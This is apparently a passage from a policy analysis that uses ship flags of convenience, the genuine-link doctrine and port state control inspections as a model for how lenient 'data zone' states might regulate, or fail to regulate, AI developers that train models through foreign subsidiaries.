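Labour standards have improved less evenly than safety. *Globalisation and de-regulation in the maritime industry* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) argued that the open-registry system seriously affected labour by letting owners recruit "crews of convenience" from developing countries. Since then, the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 has set worldwide minimum conditions for contracts, hours, food and repatriation. According to the Chamber, when inspectors focused on wages and employment contracts in 2024, they detained about 0.78% of ships in Europe and 0.3% in Asia for labour faults.

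The Chamber adds that crews from developing countries often earn more on open-registry ships than on ships under their own national flags. This may well be right, but the registries deserve only some of the credit, since the higher wages often come from agreements with the ITF, which owners sign partly to avoid boycotts by dockworkers. In 2025 ITF inspectors made more than 9,000 visits to ships under flags of convenience and recovered over $45.2 million in unpaid wages, according to the ITF's *Seafarer abandonment crisis*. They recovered about $7,800 a visit on ships with no ITF agreement and $2,700 on ships with one. The gap suggests that the union agreement protects wages in a way that the flag alone does not, although inspectors may have gone to the worst ships first.

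Under the labour convention, an owner abandons seafarers by failing to pay for their journey home, leaving them without necessary support, or cutting ties with them, which includes not paying their wages for at least two months. The ITF counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, up from 312 ships in 2024 and 20 in 2016. Better reporting may explain part of the increase. Of the 410 ships, 337 (82%) flew flags of convenience, although the ITF estimates that only about 30% of the world's 100,000 merchant ships do.

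On those figures, a ship under a flag of convenience was roughly ten times as likely to be abandoned as any other ship. The true difference is probably smaller, because the ITF reported 400 of the cases itself and watches these flags especially closely, and because many of the other ships work close to home, where a crew can leave more easily. The cases were unevenly spread across flags. Panama had the most, with 68, but Tanzania, St Kitts and Comoros had 115 between them. Liberia had 17, or about three for every thousand ships in its present fleet. The ITF lists the insurer as unknown for 192 of the abandoned ships, so quite a few flag states may not have checked whether anyone would pay to bring the crew home.

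If shipping had a race to the bottom, it was probably over tax. Open registries largely won that competition, and many traditional maritime states copied their tonnage taxes. No treaty sets a minimum tax rate, although the IMO conventions set minimum standards for safety equipment.

Ownership has stayed fairly secret as well. According to the OECD, ships must carry a running record of their flag, name, classification society and registered owner, and information that shows port officials who appoints the crew and decides how the ship is used. But the registered owner may exist only on paper. In January 2026 the ITF was still asking for a rule requiring flag states to record the beneficial owner before they register a ship.

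Safety probably improved more than ownership transparency or taxation because outsiders could check it and had their own reasons to care. An inspector can test a fire pump in a few minutes, and a coastal state has to clean up after a sinking. Inspecting a ship doesn't reveal who ultimately owns it, and low taxes in the flag state do no visible harm to the ports where the ship calls.

### What a lenient guest state could delegate

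A small state that let AI developers in a data zone operate under its law could hire others to do much of the regulatory work, as Liberia does for shipping. The table lists who might do each job.

| Duty | For an open registry | For a guest state |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the register | Private registry operator | Company-formation agent, or a contractor that lists large training runs |
| Survey and certify | Classification society | Firm that tests models, and a security auditor for the data centre |
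| Watch daily operations | Ship manager with an audited safety system | Cloud provider that sees how much computing a customer uses |
| Investigate accidents | State inquiry, often with hired experts | Hired experts, if the host state lets them in |
| Punish | Fines, loss of certificates, removal from the register | Fines, or removal of the subsidiary from the company register |

The power to dissolve a company could matter in Bahrain, whose decree protects only customers that validly exist under the law of a listed state. If that state dissolved a developer's subsidiary, the subsidiary would no longer qualify, and Bahraini law would presumably apply to its content again. But the developer could keep a second subsidiary ready in another listed state.

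AI has no full counterpart to a classification society. Outside specialists test models for dangerous abilities, and some developers let them do this before release. But ship surveyors work from detailed rules on things like steel thickness and the number of lifeboats, which engineers have revised after many accidents, and there is no comparable agreement on which test results should keep a model off the market. A ship also changes slowly between surveys, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new software soon after a test. Insurers generally don't refuse to cover developers whose models lack a certificate, so a developer that skips the tests may lose nothing commercially.

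The conflict of interest would also be worse. A large classification society surveys thousands of ships, so it can withstand losing an owner who complains. A firm that tests only the most advanced models might have a handful of possible customers, and losing one could ruin it. Cloud providers would be in a similar position if governments asked them to report on their biggest tenants. A guest state could reduce the pressure by choosing the tester itself and paying it from a fee that every developer owed, whatever the result. It could also make the tester liable for careless work in the courts of the countries where the harm occurred, as RINA was in France.

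A guest state competing for developers would have little reason to do either. It could approve several testers and let each developer choose, which is how owners of poor ships get poor surveys. The guarantee that the Saudi draft requires for an extended hub would at least give the guest state some reason to want a strict tester, but a state on Bahrain's list could leave its developers untested without breaking any promise.

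## Whether a required link between ship and state has worked

UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. Barnes (2015), in *Flag States*, found that no tribunal had ever upheld a claim that the link was missing, even though the requirement appears to bar purely nominal flags, such as a Liberian flag on a ship whose only tie to Liberia is a company with a registered agent.

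### From majority ownership to a "genuine link"

Early proposals were more specific than the rule in UNCLOS. In 1896 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, proposed that a ship fly a state's flag only if nationals of that state, or a national company, owned more than half of it. The International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts treaties for the United Nations, returned to the idea in 1951. Its rapporteur on the law of the sea, J.P.A. François, argued that a state with no real connection to a ship's owners and crew would find it hard to regulate the ship.

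Churchill and Hedley (2000), in *The Meaning of the "Genuine Link" Requirement*, trace the wording from there. They wrote the study for the ITF, which opposes flags of convenience, but kept to the legal question and reached fairly cautious conclusions. By 1955 the Commission had a draft under which each state could set its own conditions for registration, but other states had to recognise a ship's nationality only if the ship passed an ownership test. A ship passed if the flag state owned it, or if more than half of it belonged to nationals or legal residents of that state, to a partnership made up mostly of such people, or to a company formed under the state's law with its registered office there.

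The clause on companies would have let in most of the ships the test was meant to keep out, because a Liberian company with one ship, no staff and an agent's address in Monrovia still has a registered office in Liberia. The Commission's 1951 text had required a head office in the flag state, which is harder to fake. The Commission also considered requiring some of the crew to be nationals, but dropped the idea because some states had too few trained seafarers.

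When governments commented on the draft, the Netherlands doubted that detailed rules could work and proposed requiring only a "genuine connection". Britain wanted to require the flag state to exercise effective control. The Commission's final draft of 1956 was closer to the Dutch proposal. It let states fix their own conditions but required a genuine link "for purposes of recognition" by other states. The Commission explained that national practice varied too much for a few criteria to cover it, and that most of its members preferred a vague criterion to none.

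Under the 1956 draft, other states could refuse to recognise the nationality of a ship that lacked the required link to its flag state. When governments met in Geneva in 1958 to turn the draft into a treaty, Liberia, Panama, the United States and West Germany objected to this provision. It was unclear what would happen to an unrecognised ship, or whether any state's navy could board it. A committee voted 39 to 13 against Liberia's proposal to delete the words on recognition, but the full conference then deleted them by 30 votes to 15, with 17 abstentions.

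The conference also added an Italian proposal that the flag state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships. The traditional maritime states saw this as an essential part of the link, while the states with open registries saw it as a separate duty. Both sides could therefore vote for the article, which passed unanimously and became Article 5 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas.

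UNCLOS kept the link in Article 91 but moved the wording on control to Article 94, with the other duties of flag states. Lawyers disagree about whether this weakened the link, strengthened it or changed nothing. Churchill and Hedley think the drafters only wanted to avoid repeating themselves. That seems the most likely explanation, because the conference hardly discussed the link.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

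The word "genuine" probably came from a 1955 International Court of Justice case about a person's citizenship. Friedrich Nottebohm was born a German in 1881, and from 1905 he lived for much of his life in Guatemala and ran his business there. In 1939 he became a citizen of Liechtenstein, where he had little connection beyond a brother he sometimes visited. Liechtenstein later sued Guatemala over its treatment of him. The court held that Liechtenstein could grant citizenship to anyone it liked, but could not bring a claim against Guatemala on behalf of a citizen with so few ties to Liechtenstein.

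In the Nottebohm case, the court decided only whether one state could sue another on a citizen's behalf, though opponents of flags of convenience could see the attraction of applying the ruling to ships. The court had looked at where Nottebohm lived, where his family and business were and where his loyalties lay, and a ship has no family or loyalties. Companies fit the comparison poorly too. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the court refused to let Belgium sue over the losses of Belgian shareholders in a company formed in Canada. Judge Philip Jessup argued in a separate opinion that people, ships and companies all needed a genuine link before other states had to recognise their nationality, but the court did not adopt this as a general rule.

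In 1960 the International Court of Justice had a chance to say what the "genuine link" meant for ships, but it avoided the question. The treaty that set up the IMO's predecessor, the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, created a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members, at least eight of them from the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia had the third-largest registered tonnage and Panama the eighth, but the other members left both out when they filled those seats. Norway and the Netherlands defended the choice partly on the basis of the genuine link. Norway argued that effective control was the only indispensable tie, and that all the ties had to be considered together.

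The court advised, by nine votes to five, that the committee was improperly constituted. It read "largest" to mean the largest registered tonnage, regardless of who owned the ships. The majority thought this much more practicable than tracing owners, and considered the genuine link irrelevant. They were interpreting one phrase in one treaty, so they did not decide whether Liberia had a genuine link with its fleet. But their opinion meant that a state could claim a seat on the ship safety committee based on foreign-owned ships.

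### The Saiga and the Virginia G

In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the court in Hamburg that UNCLOS created, finally had to deal with the link. The case was about the Saiga, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of St Vincent and the Grenadines and had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea arrested it in October 1997 for breaking customs law, and St Vincent took Guinea to the tribunal.

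Guinea first argued that the ship had no nationality. St Vincent had given it a provisional certificate that expired on 12 September 1997, and issued a permanent one only on 28 November, after the ship's arrest. St Vincent replied that a ship stays on the register until someone removes it, just as a person remains a citizen after a passport expires. The judges in ITLOS's *Navire « Saiga » (No. 2)* (1999) noted that Guinea had not questioned the registration until October 1998, and that its own authorities had earlier summoned St Vincent as the party liable for the master's conduct. They held that Guinea had not proved that the ship lacked nationality and could no longer raise the argument. The tribunal's president, Thomas Mensah, voted with the majority despite "serious doubts" about the registration, according to an ITLOS press summary (1999).

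Guinea also argued that a genuine link required more than registration. The flag state had to be able to make and enforce law against the ship's owner or operator, because otherwise it could not carry out its duties. Without that authority, Guinea said, there was no genuine link, so Guinea did not have to recognise the ship's nationality and St Vincent had no right to sue over it.

St Vincent answered that nothing in UNCLOS made the link a condition of nationality, and that it had a link with the Saiga anyway. A company formed in St Vincent represented the owner there. Vincentian authorities checked that the ship complied with the IMO's treaties, and approved classification societies surveyed it at least once a year. Vincentian law also gave local seafarers preference for jobs on board, although the Saiga's crew was Ukrainian. Almost any open registry could offer similar evidence, since it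 takes only a local agent and a contract with surveyors.

The tribunal first considered whether a missing link would allow another state to reject a ship's nationality. Article 91 did not settle this, so the judges turned to the drafting history and found that the 1958 conference had removed the words on recognition. They also pointed out that under Article 94, a state that suspects poor control can only report the facts to the flag state. They concluded that the link was meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration. Guinea lost on this point by 18 votes to 2. The tribunal spent one sentence on whether St Vincent had a genuine link with the Saiga, finding Guinea's evidence insufficient.

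Churchill and Hedley criticise this reasoning. The requirement for a link is in the article on nationality, not the one on duties, and it would be pointless if nothing followed when the link was absent. They suggest that a flag state without a genuine link should lose the right to bring claims on the ship's behalf, as Liechtenstein did with Nottebohm. That penalty would be sensible but hard to apply without a definition of the link. The tribunal did not strictly need to decide what follows from a missing link, because Guinea had failed to show that the link was missing.

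Guinea's remaining remedy was a complaint to St Vincent. But the tribunal added that states can use UNCLOS dispute procedures to contest how another state applies the nationality rules. Barnes also thinks a flag state that fails to control its ships may be liable under general international law. Either route could take years, and the complaining state would have to prove bad supervision, usually from records that the flag state or the shipowner holds.

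Guinea-Bissau arrested the Virginia G, a tanker under Panama's flag, in August 2009 for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its waters, and confiscated the ship and its fuel. Before ITLOS, it too objected that the ship had no genuine link to its flag state. In 2014 the tribunal again found that a state does not need a genuine link before it grants nationality, and it ruled for Panama on the confiscation, the American Society of International Law reported. Judge Jesus, one of the dissenters, disagreed with the majority's reasoning on both the link and the confiscation (*M/V “Virginia G” (Diss. op. Jesus)*).

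Barnes reads the two judgments as merging the genuine link into the duty of effective control. Barnes finds this logical, because a state that really controls a ship can hardly have no link with it. This merger also means that the link requirement no longer prevents any ship from joining any register.

### The 1986 treaty and the 2026 guidelines

Governments had already tried to put the missing definition into a treaty. From the 1970s, developing countries without open registries argued at UNCTAD that flags of convenience were taking ships that might otherwise have joined their own fleets. They wanted owners, managers and crews all to be nationals of the flag state. Many rich maritime states had supported a strong link in 1958, but by now their own shipowners had moved to foreign flags, and they opposed any economic definition. After three sessions between 1984 and 1986, the two sides settled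 on a compromise, the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. A flag state would have had to:

- run a competent maritime administration and keep a register from which others could readily identify a ship's owner and operator;
- choose between a rule on ownership, with "appropriate provisions" for its nationals to share in owning ships, and a rule on crews, under which nationals or residents made up a "satisfactory part" of them;
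- make sure that the shipowning company was established in the country or had its principal place of business there, or else had a local representative who could answer legal claims.

The convention does not define "appropriate" or "satisfactory". The third requirement allowed a local representative instead of a local company, so a shipowner could have met it with the kind of agent open registries already supply. Barnes considers the conditions so open-ended that they would not have constrained states even if the treaty had come into force.

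The treaty needed ratification by 40 states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage. By the end of 1999, eleven states with about 1.4% of the tonnage had ratified it, including Bulgaria, Ghana, Iraq and Mexico. None was a traditional maritime state or a flag-of-convenience state. Developing countries had wanted the treaty in order to attract ships, but it could not take effect unless states that already had ships agreed to it. By ratifying, the flag-of-convenience states would have accepted new duties for no obvious gain, and the rich maritime states would have made business harder for their own shipowners.

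The IMO has recently tried a more modest approach, which is to issue guidelines on ship registration. Its Legal Committee received a report on fraudulent registration in April 2024 and decided in March 2025 to write the guidelines by 2027, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. It approved them in April 2026. PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines* (2026) shows that the problem was growing. The committee heard that 529 ships had been recorded under false flags in the past year.

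IMO issued its *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* as a circular on 4 June 2026. Under the guidelines, registries should check company documents, directors, shareholders and passports, "or beneficial ownership information", and screen everyone involved against sanctions lists. Before permanent registration, they should see proof that the previous registry has removed the ship. They should also set out the conditions for provisional registration, which might have made the Saiga case easier to decide. A state that hires a private company to run its register should have a contract that defines the company's tasks and how the government will supervise it. If a registry removes a ship for breaking rules, it should tell the service that issues ships' permanent identification numbers, so that the next registry can find out.

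The guidelines are not binding. The "or" before beneficial ownership also seems to let a registry check only the company's own papers. The guidelines cite Article 91 for each state's right to manage its own register but omit the genuine link required by the same article. Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* says they help fill a gap, because no binding international framework regulates ship registration. The lack of such a framework shows how little came of the 1986 treaty.

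LISCR, the private company that runs Liberia's register, joined the working group on the guidelines, according to its *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026). The group also dealt with a wider review of how states could use or extend the IMO's treaties against unlawful operations and substandard ships. Liberia has much more reason to want rules that expose fraudulent competitors than a definition of the link that might exclude its own customers.

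### How a subsidiary passes the data-zone tests

The data-zone laws use a company test much like the one in the Commission's 1955 draft. Bahrain's decree uses the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established", in the translation by Bahrain's Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission. The Saudi draft uses domicile or incorporation for its virtual hubs.

In the earlier example, a developer from country A trains a model in C through a subsidiary in B and sells access in D. If C has the same law as Bahrain, a certificate of incorporation shows that the subsidiary validly exists in B and was "constituted" there. No one has to ask who owns the subsidiary, where its directors live or whether it has employees, although A could still argue that the subsidiary's domicile is in A.

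The Saudi draft may settle that argument in the developer's favour. According to Pinsent Masons, the service provider chooses the foreign law from those of the states where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. If Saudi Arabia had approved both A and B, the provider could presumably pick B to please the customer, even if everyone agreed the subsidiary's real domicile was in A.

Bahrain can also list part of a foreign country if that part has its own laws. A federal country might therefore offer several legal systems, and a developer could form its subsidiary in whichever listed province or state had the lightest rules.

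In one respect, the tie in a data zone is weaker than the one between a shipowner and Liberia. Liberia's registry issues papers for each ship and records its size, age and owner of record. B's company registrar knows that a company exists, but does not have to be told that the company is training a model or that C has promised to apply B's law to it. If nobody tells B's government about a training run, it cannot supervise the run, however conscientious it is.

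### What stricter tests would exclude

A host state could ask for more than a certificate of incorporation. The table compares four tests that C might apply before accepting B's law.

| Test | Requirement | What it would exclude | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real seat | The subsidiary's managers make its main decisions in B | Companies that managers in A run from a distance | Hold board meetings in B and appoint local directors who follow A's instructions |
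| Ownership | People from B own most of the shares | Nearly all subsidiaries of foreign developers, including honest ones | Give local nominees the shares, and keep control through loans, licences or options |
| Staff | The people who train the model work in B | Companies that exist only on paper, and most developers if B is small | Move a few engineers to B and buy the rest of the work from the parent company |
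| Inspection | B's regulator can examine the training run in C and stop it | Guest states that have no such regulator or have made no agreement with C | Choose a B whose regulator has the powers but seldom uses them |

Some European countries have traditionally used the real-seat test in company law. Of the four, it deals most directly with the subsidiary in B, because it would put C back under the law of A. But its value depends on how closely someone investigates. A company can easily produce minutes of a board meeting, but it is hard for an outsider to get the emails showing who really decided to start a training run.

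Britain tried an ownership test on fishing boats in the 1980s, after Spanish firms began forming British companies to buy British-flagged boats. This let the boats fish from Britain's share of European catches, which was larger than Spain's. The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 required a company that owned a British fishing boat to have its principal place of business in Britain. British citizens living there had to own at least 75% of its shares and make up at least 75% of its directors. Britain defended these rules partly as a way to secure a genuine link. In the Factortame cases, the European Court of Justice ruled that the nationality conditions broke European law against discrimination, and it dismissed the argument about the link in one sentence.

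The case shows that a state can write a test that a paper company fails, but that the test may conflict with treaties that let companies from one member country set up freely in another. Many states that might host AI companies, or that those companies might come from, have signed such treaties. An ownership rule would also be crude for AI. Shareholders in a large developer may live in dozens of countries, so the rule could exclude a company whose managers, staff and computers were all in B.

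A requirement to employ people in B would face the same difficulty that made the International Law Commission drop its rule on crews, because few countries have enough people who can train the most advanced models. It would stop small states from selling their law to foreign developers, which may be what its supporters want, but also from using a data zone for a local company that relied on foreign engineers.

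Britain had more success with a requirement that some Spanish-owned boats with British licences operate from British ports, which the companies also challenged. Advocate General Jean Mischo, one of the court's legal advisers, wrote that a state could reasonably think itself unable to make the required checks on a boat that never came to its ports. He also thought that a registered address and tax payments in Britain did not by themselves give Britain enough control, noting that flag-of-convenience states ask for those too.

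A training run cannot travel to B, so B's inspectors would have to go to C or connect to the data centre remotely. B could order access to the training records under Bahrain's decree, but only if it had a law that applied to the run and people who could understand the records.

### Whether control matters more than connection

Many maritime lawyers would say that all these tests except inspection measure the wrong thing. Herman Meyers, who wrote the standard book on the nationality of ships in 1967, thought the genuine link was whatever gave the flag state enough authority over the ship, and did not think it had to involve local owners or crew. Daniel O'Connell, another authority on the law of the sea, doubted that an explicit connection between a state and a shipowner could be established when the owner was a company. The fairly good safety records of Liberia and the Marshall Islands have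 since given these lawyers' view some support.

Outsiders can check a company's address or shareholders before a ship sails, but they usually learn about poor control only after something has gone wrong. As a partial answer, Churchill and Hedley would look at whether the flag state has the means of control in place when it registers the ship, such as enough qualified people to survey it and check the crew's certificates. Under a similar rule for data zones, C would ask whether B had a law covering the training run, staff who could judge test results, and an agreement giving them access. Meeting these conditions would not prove that B intended to use its means of control, but it would rule out cases where B had never heard of the project.

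A state's connection to a company also gives it more control over an AI developer than over a shipowner. A flag state can put pressure on an owner on another continent by withdrawing a ship's certificates, but B cannot put similar pressure on a developer that can form another subsidiary elsewhere. A has jurisdiction over the engineers, the parent company and its directors. A real-seat test would therefore give authority to the state best able to use it, although it would achieve little if A did not want to regulate the developer either.

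Negotiators on fishing combined the two approaches. In 1993 an expert group at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization proposed defining the genuine link for fishing vessels by the nationality of the real owners and the place from which they controlled the vessel. Governments could not agree on this definition and dropped it. The treaty they adopted that year instead forbids a state to authorise a vessel to fish on the high seas unless the state is satisfied that its links with the vessel allow it to carry out its responsibilities. A shipowner may still choose the flag, but the vessel also needs a permit from a state that has considered whether it can supervise the fishing.

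C could do the same for large training runs. It could let the subsidiary in B rent computers on the basis of its certificate, but apply B's law to the run only after B's regulator had authorised the run in writing and agreed to inspect it. A lenient B might still authorise anything. But C would be in a stronger position than Guinea was in Hamburg, because it would decide when to withdraw its own law and could refuse if B's supervision looked inadequate. C might be reluctant to refuse, however, because it built the data zone to attract customers and would be turning one away.

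## How port inspections work and what they achieved

A port state's inspectors can board a ship, test its lifeboats and keep it in port until the owner repairs it, without having to settle whether the ship has a genuine link with its flag state. Governments had this power long before they organised themselves to use it. They did so largely because another Liberian-flagged tanker was wrecked off Brittany.

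### The Amoco Cadiz and the Paris memorandum

On 16 March 1978 the steering gear of the Amoco Cadiz failed off the Breton coast. The ship drifted onto rocks and lost its whole cargo, about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil, nearly twice as much as the Torrey Canyon had carried. The Amoco Cadiz belonged to a subsidiary of Standard Oil of Indiana, an American oil company. An American court later found that the company had not maintained the steering gear properly.

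French inspectors had no chance to find the fault, because the tanker was sailing from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam and was not due to stop in France. Protecting France's beaches therefore depended partly on how well other countries inspected ships. A country that inspected more strictly than its neighbours also risked losing trade to their ports.

Earlier that month, several North Sea states had agreed in The Hague to check crews' living and working conditions. After the spill, European governments wanted the checks to cover safety and pollution too. In January 1982, the maritime authorities of fourteen countries signed a broader agreement in Paris, which took effect that July. According to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, the agreement now has 27 member authorities, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe. The members have suspended Russia.

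At first, each authority aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, so a ship could be inspected in several countries or not at all. *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a notice from the shipowners' mutual insurer UK P&I Club, describes the system that replaced this target, in which the members share the work of inspecting every ship that visits the region and each has a yearly quota.

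Asian and Pacific authorities signed a similar memorandum in Tokyo in 1993. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, they carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. That is more than twice as many as the Paris group. Other regional agreements cover Latin America, the Caribbean, the Indian Ocean, the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Gulf and part of Africa. The US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

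### The legal basis

A state's authority to inspect ships comes from its sovereignty over its ports, and the main treaties on safety, pollution and labour confirm it. The Paris memorandum mostly sets out how its members use that authority. It is an agreement between maritime administrations, not a treaty, but the European Union has made a similar system binding on its members through a directive.

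The memorandum applies the technical standards in existing conventions and protocols and creates none of its own. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) lists seventeen of these agreements, on matters from fire safety to ballast water. Each authority enforces only those that its own state has joined.

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a flag state might hope to attract owners by staying out. To counter this, port authorities under the memorandum must give ships from states outside a convention "no more favourable treatment" than ships from states that have joined. For example, a flag state that has not joined the Maritime Labour Convention is not bound by it, but its ships have to meet the same conditions as other ships when they enter a port whose state has joined.

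Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* (2022), a help page of the Bahamas registry, explains that the clause protects ships of states that have ratified a convention from being undercut by ships of states that have not. An open registry that has accepted the conventions therefore has good reason to support the clause. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) also discourages states from staying out of the conventions, because ships from non-parties normally get a more detailed inspection under it.

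### From risk score to detention

Inspectors cannot examine every ship at every port call, so a shared database gives each ship a risk score and recalculates it daily. The points below come from the Centre for International Law's text of the memorandum.

| Factor | What counts against the ship | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| Age | More than 12 years | 1 |
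| Flag | On the black list of poorly performing flags | 1 or 2, depending on how poorly |
| Classification society | Low or very low performance | 1 |
| Management company | Low or very low performance | 2 |
| Record | Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high-risk. A 16-year-old bulk carrier under the flag of Vanuatu, which is on the black list, gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, for a total of five. Under the Liberian flag it would have three points, which would make it a standard-risk ship and roughly halve the number of routine inspections.

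To count as low-risk, a ship must fly the flag of a white-listed state that has had an IMO audit, and its management company and classification society must be highly rated. It must also have had no detentions in the past three years and no more than five faults at any inspection. Inspectors then don't inspect it again for two to three years, unless something unexpected happens.

The score for the management company partly gets round the secrecy described earlier, because inspectors can use it without knowing who profits from a ship. An owner can put each ship into a separate company and register it under a different flag, but the database still groups the ships by the company that manages their safety. A ban on one ship counts against that manager's whole fleet for three years.

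An inspection then goes roughly as follows:

1. **Selection.** A high-risk ship becomes due five to six months after its last inspection in the region, and a standard-risk ship after ten to twelve. During that period a port may inspect the ship, and once it ends a port must. A collision on the way to port or a suspected illegal discharge triggers an extra inspection.
2. **Boarding.** The inspector checks the certificates and walks through the bridge, living quarters, galley, decks, holds and engine room. Anything seriously wrong, such as a missing certificate, gives "clear grounds" for a closer look. On a high-risk ship the inspector makes an expanded inspection from the start.
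3. **Deficiencies.** The inspector lists each fault in a report to the master, with the action required. Many faults are minor enough for the ship to sail and put them right later.
4. **Detention.** If a fault is clearly dangerous to safety, health or the environment, the port keeps the ship until the danger is gone, or lets it go to a repair yard under conditions. It informs the flag state and, where relevant, the classification society. The owner must pay for the inspection before the ship can leave, and an appeal does not release it in the meantime.
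5. **Banning.** After repeated detentions, ports throughout the region may refuse the ship entry.

Port inspectors are not allowed to have a commercial interest in the port or the ship, or to work for a classification society. Because their salaries do not depend on the shipowner's goodwill, port inspections avoid the main conflict of interest in the surveys that flag states delegate.

The 2019 text allows a ban when a ship under a poorly rated flag has been detained three times within two or three years, depending on the flag. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second at least 12 and a third at least 24. Under the amended EU rules, which apply from July 2027, ships under highly rated flags can also be banned after three detentions in two years. A ship that cannot meet the conditions for return after a third ban is permanently barred from EU ports.

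In 2025 inspectors found at least one fault in 9,879 of 16,474 inspections (60%), according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But they detained ships in only 688 inspections (4.18%) and issued 19 bans. From 2023 to 2025 they issued 45 bans, 33 of them for repeated detentions. Most of the others were for ships that had left port on the promise of going to a repair yard but did not arrive there.

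### White, grey and black lists

Each year the Paris group publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on the previous three years of inspections. It compares each flag's detentions with a yardstick of 7% of inspections, and allows for luck because even a good flag can have a few bad ships inspected in a row. The limits are:

*N* × *p* ± (0.5 + *z* × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

Here *N* is the number of inspections, *p* is the 7% yardstick and *z* is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty. The 0.5 corrects for detentions being whole numbers. The 2025 annual report still uses these constants.

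For a flag with 1,000 inspections:

1. The yardstick gives 1,000 × 0.07 = 70 detentions.
2. The square root of 1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93 is about 8.07. This is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the count would typically vary by chance.
3. Multiplying by 1.645 and adding 0.5 gives a margin of about 13.8.
4. The limits are therefore about 56.2 and 83.8.

The flag is on the white list with 56 detentions or fewer, on the grey list with 57 to 83, and on the black list with 84 or more. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on any list.

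The current lists cover 69 flags, with 40 on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. The three largest open registries are all on the white list. The table compares them with a traditional maritime state and two flags near the bottom, using the Paris MoU's figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Rank | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3 | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
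| Marshall Islands | 21 | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 29 | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 36 | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 67 | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 69 | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The gap between Panama and Cameroon is much larger than the gap between Panama and Norway. But a place on the white list is a fairly modest achievement. The detention rate across all flags averaged about 4.0% over the three years, and Liberia and Panama both did worse than that but still made the list fairly comfortably.

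The formula makes it harder for small fleets to reach the white list. Lithuania had only three detentions in 107 inspections, a rate of 2.8%, but it is on the grey list because a rate based on so few inspections could be low by chance. Panama had twice that rate but is on the white list because its thousands of inspections show quite reliably that its rate is below 7%.

The method will change on 6 July 2027, when high, medium and low performance lists replace the three colours. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains the new method for classification societies and describes it as consistent with the one for flags. A society will count as high-performing if its detention rate is below the overall average, and as low-performing if its rate is at least twice the average. If the Paris group applies the same thresholds to flags, the figures above would put the Marshall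 Islands in the top group, while Liberia and Panama would drop to the middle group.

A port's judgement of a flag could reflect local conditions or its inspectors' habits, so it is useful to compare lists from different regions. Seven of the ten flags on the Paris black list, including Cameroon, Comoros, Tanzania and Togo, are also among the low performers in Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* (2026). Sierra Leone did much better in the Paris region, where inspectors detained 5.8% of its ships, than in the Tokyo region, where they detained 13.6%, perhaps because different owners use the flag in each. Fu's *Deficiency performance analysis of flag states using inspection data* measured how well flag states supervise their ships, using inspection records from both regions for 2017 to 2022 and a model that also estimated the effects of factors such as ship type. Its results broadly agreed with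 the lists.

### Whether inspections made ships safer

The detention rate alone is not enough to judge whether inspections work. In the Paris MoU region it rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, which could mean that ships were in worse condition or that inspectors got better at choosing which ones to board. The Paris MoU treats the increase as a possible sign of falling standards, but found no particular type of fault behind it.

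Following the same ships over time provides more useful evidence. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. They modelled the number of faults at each inspection, allowing for factors including the ship's age, type and flag. In 874 cases where they could compare successive inspections, they found 63% fewer reported faults at the later inspection.

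Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. A ship with an unusually bad result tends to have a more ordinary one next time, even if nobody does anything about it. Owners might also fix only the items on the inspector's list. But 63% is a large reduction, and owners who know an inspector will return have an obvious reason to make repairs. Inspections probably caused a good part of it.

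Fewer faults should mean fewer accidents, but this is harder to show because serious accidents are rare. A direct test would compare the later accidents of inspected ships with those of similar uninspected ships.

Some broad claims about accidents rest on less direct evidence. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) credited port inspections with a major role in the decline of accidents over the previous decade, but its data, from 42,000 inspections around the Indian Ocean, covered faults, not accidents. The Tokyo group says that a strong correlation between casualty and detention rates in its region proves that the system works. But both rates would also fall together if ships improved because owners replaced old ones, even if inspections had no effect.

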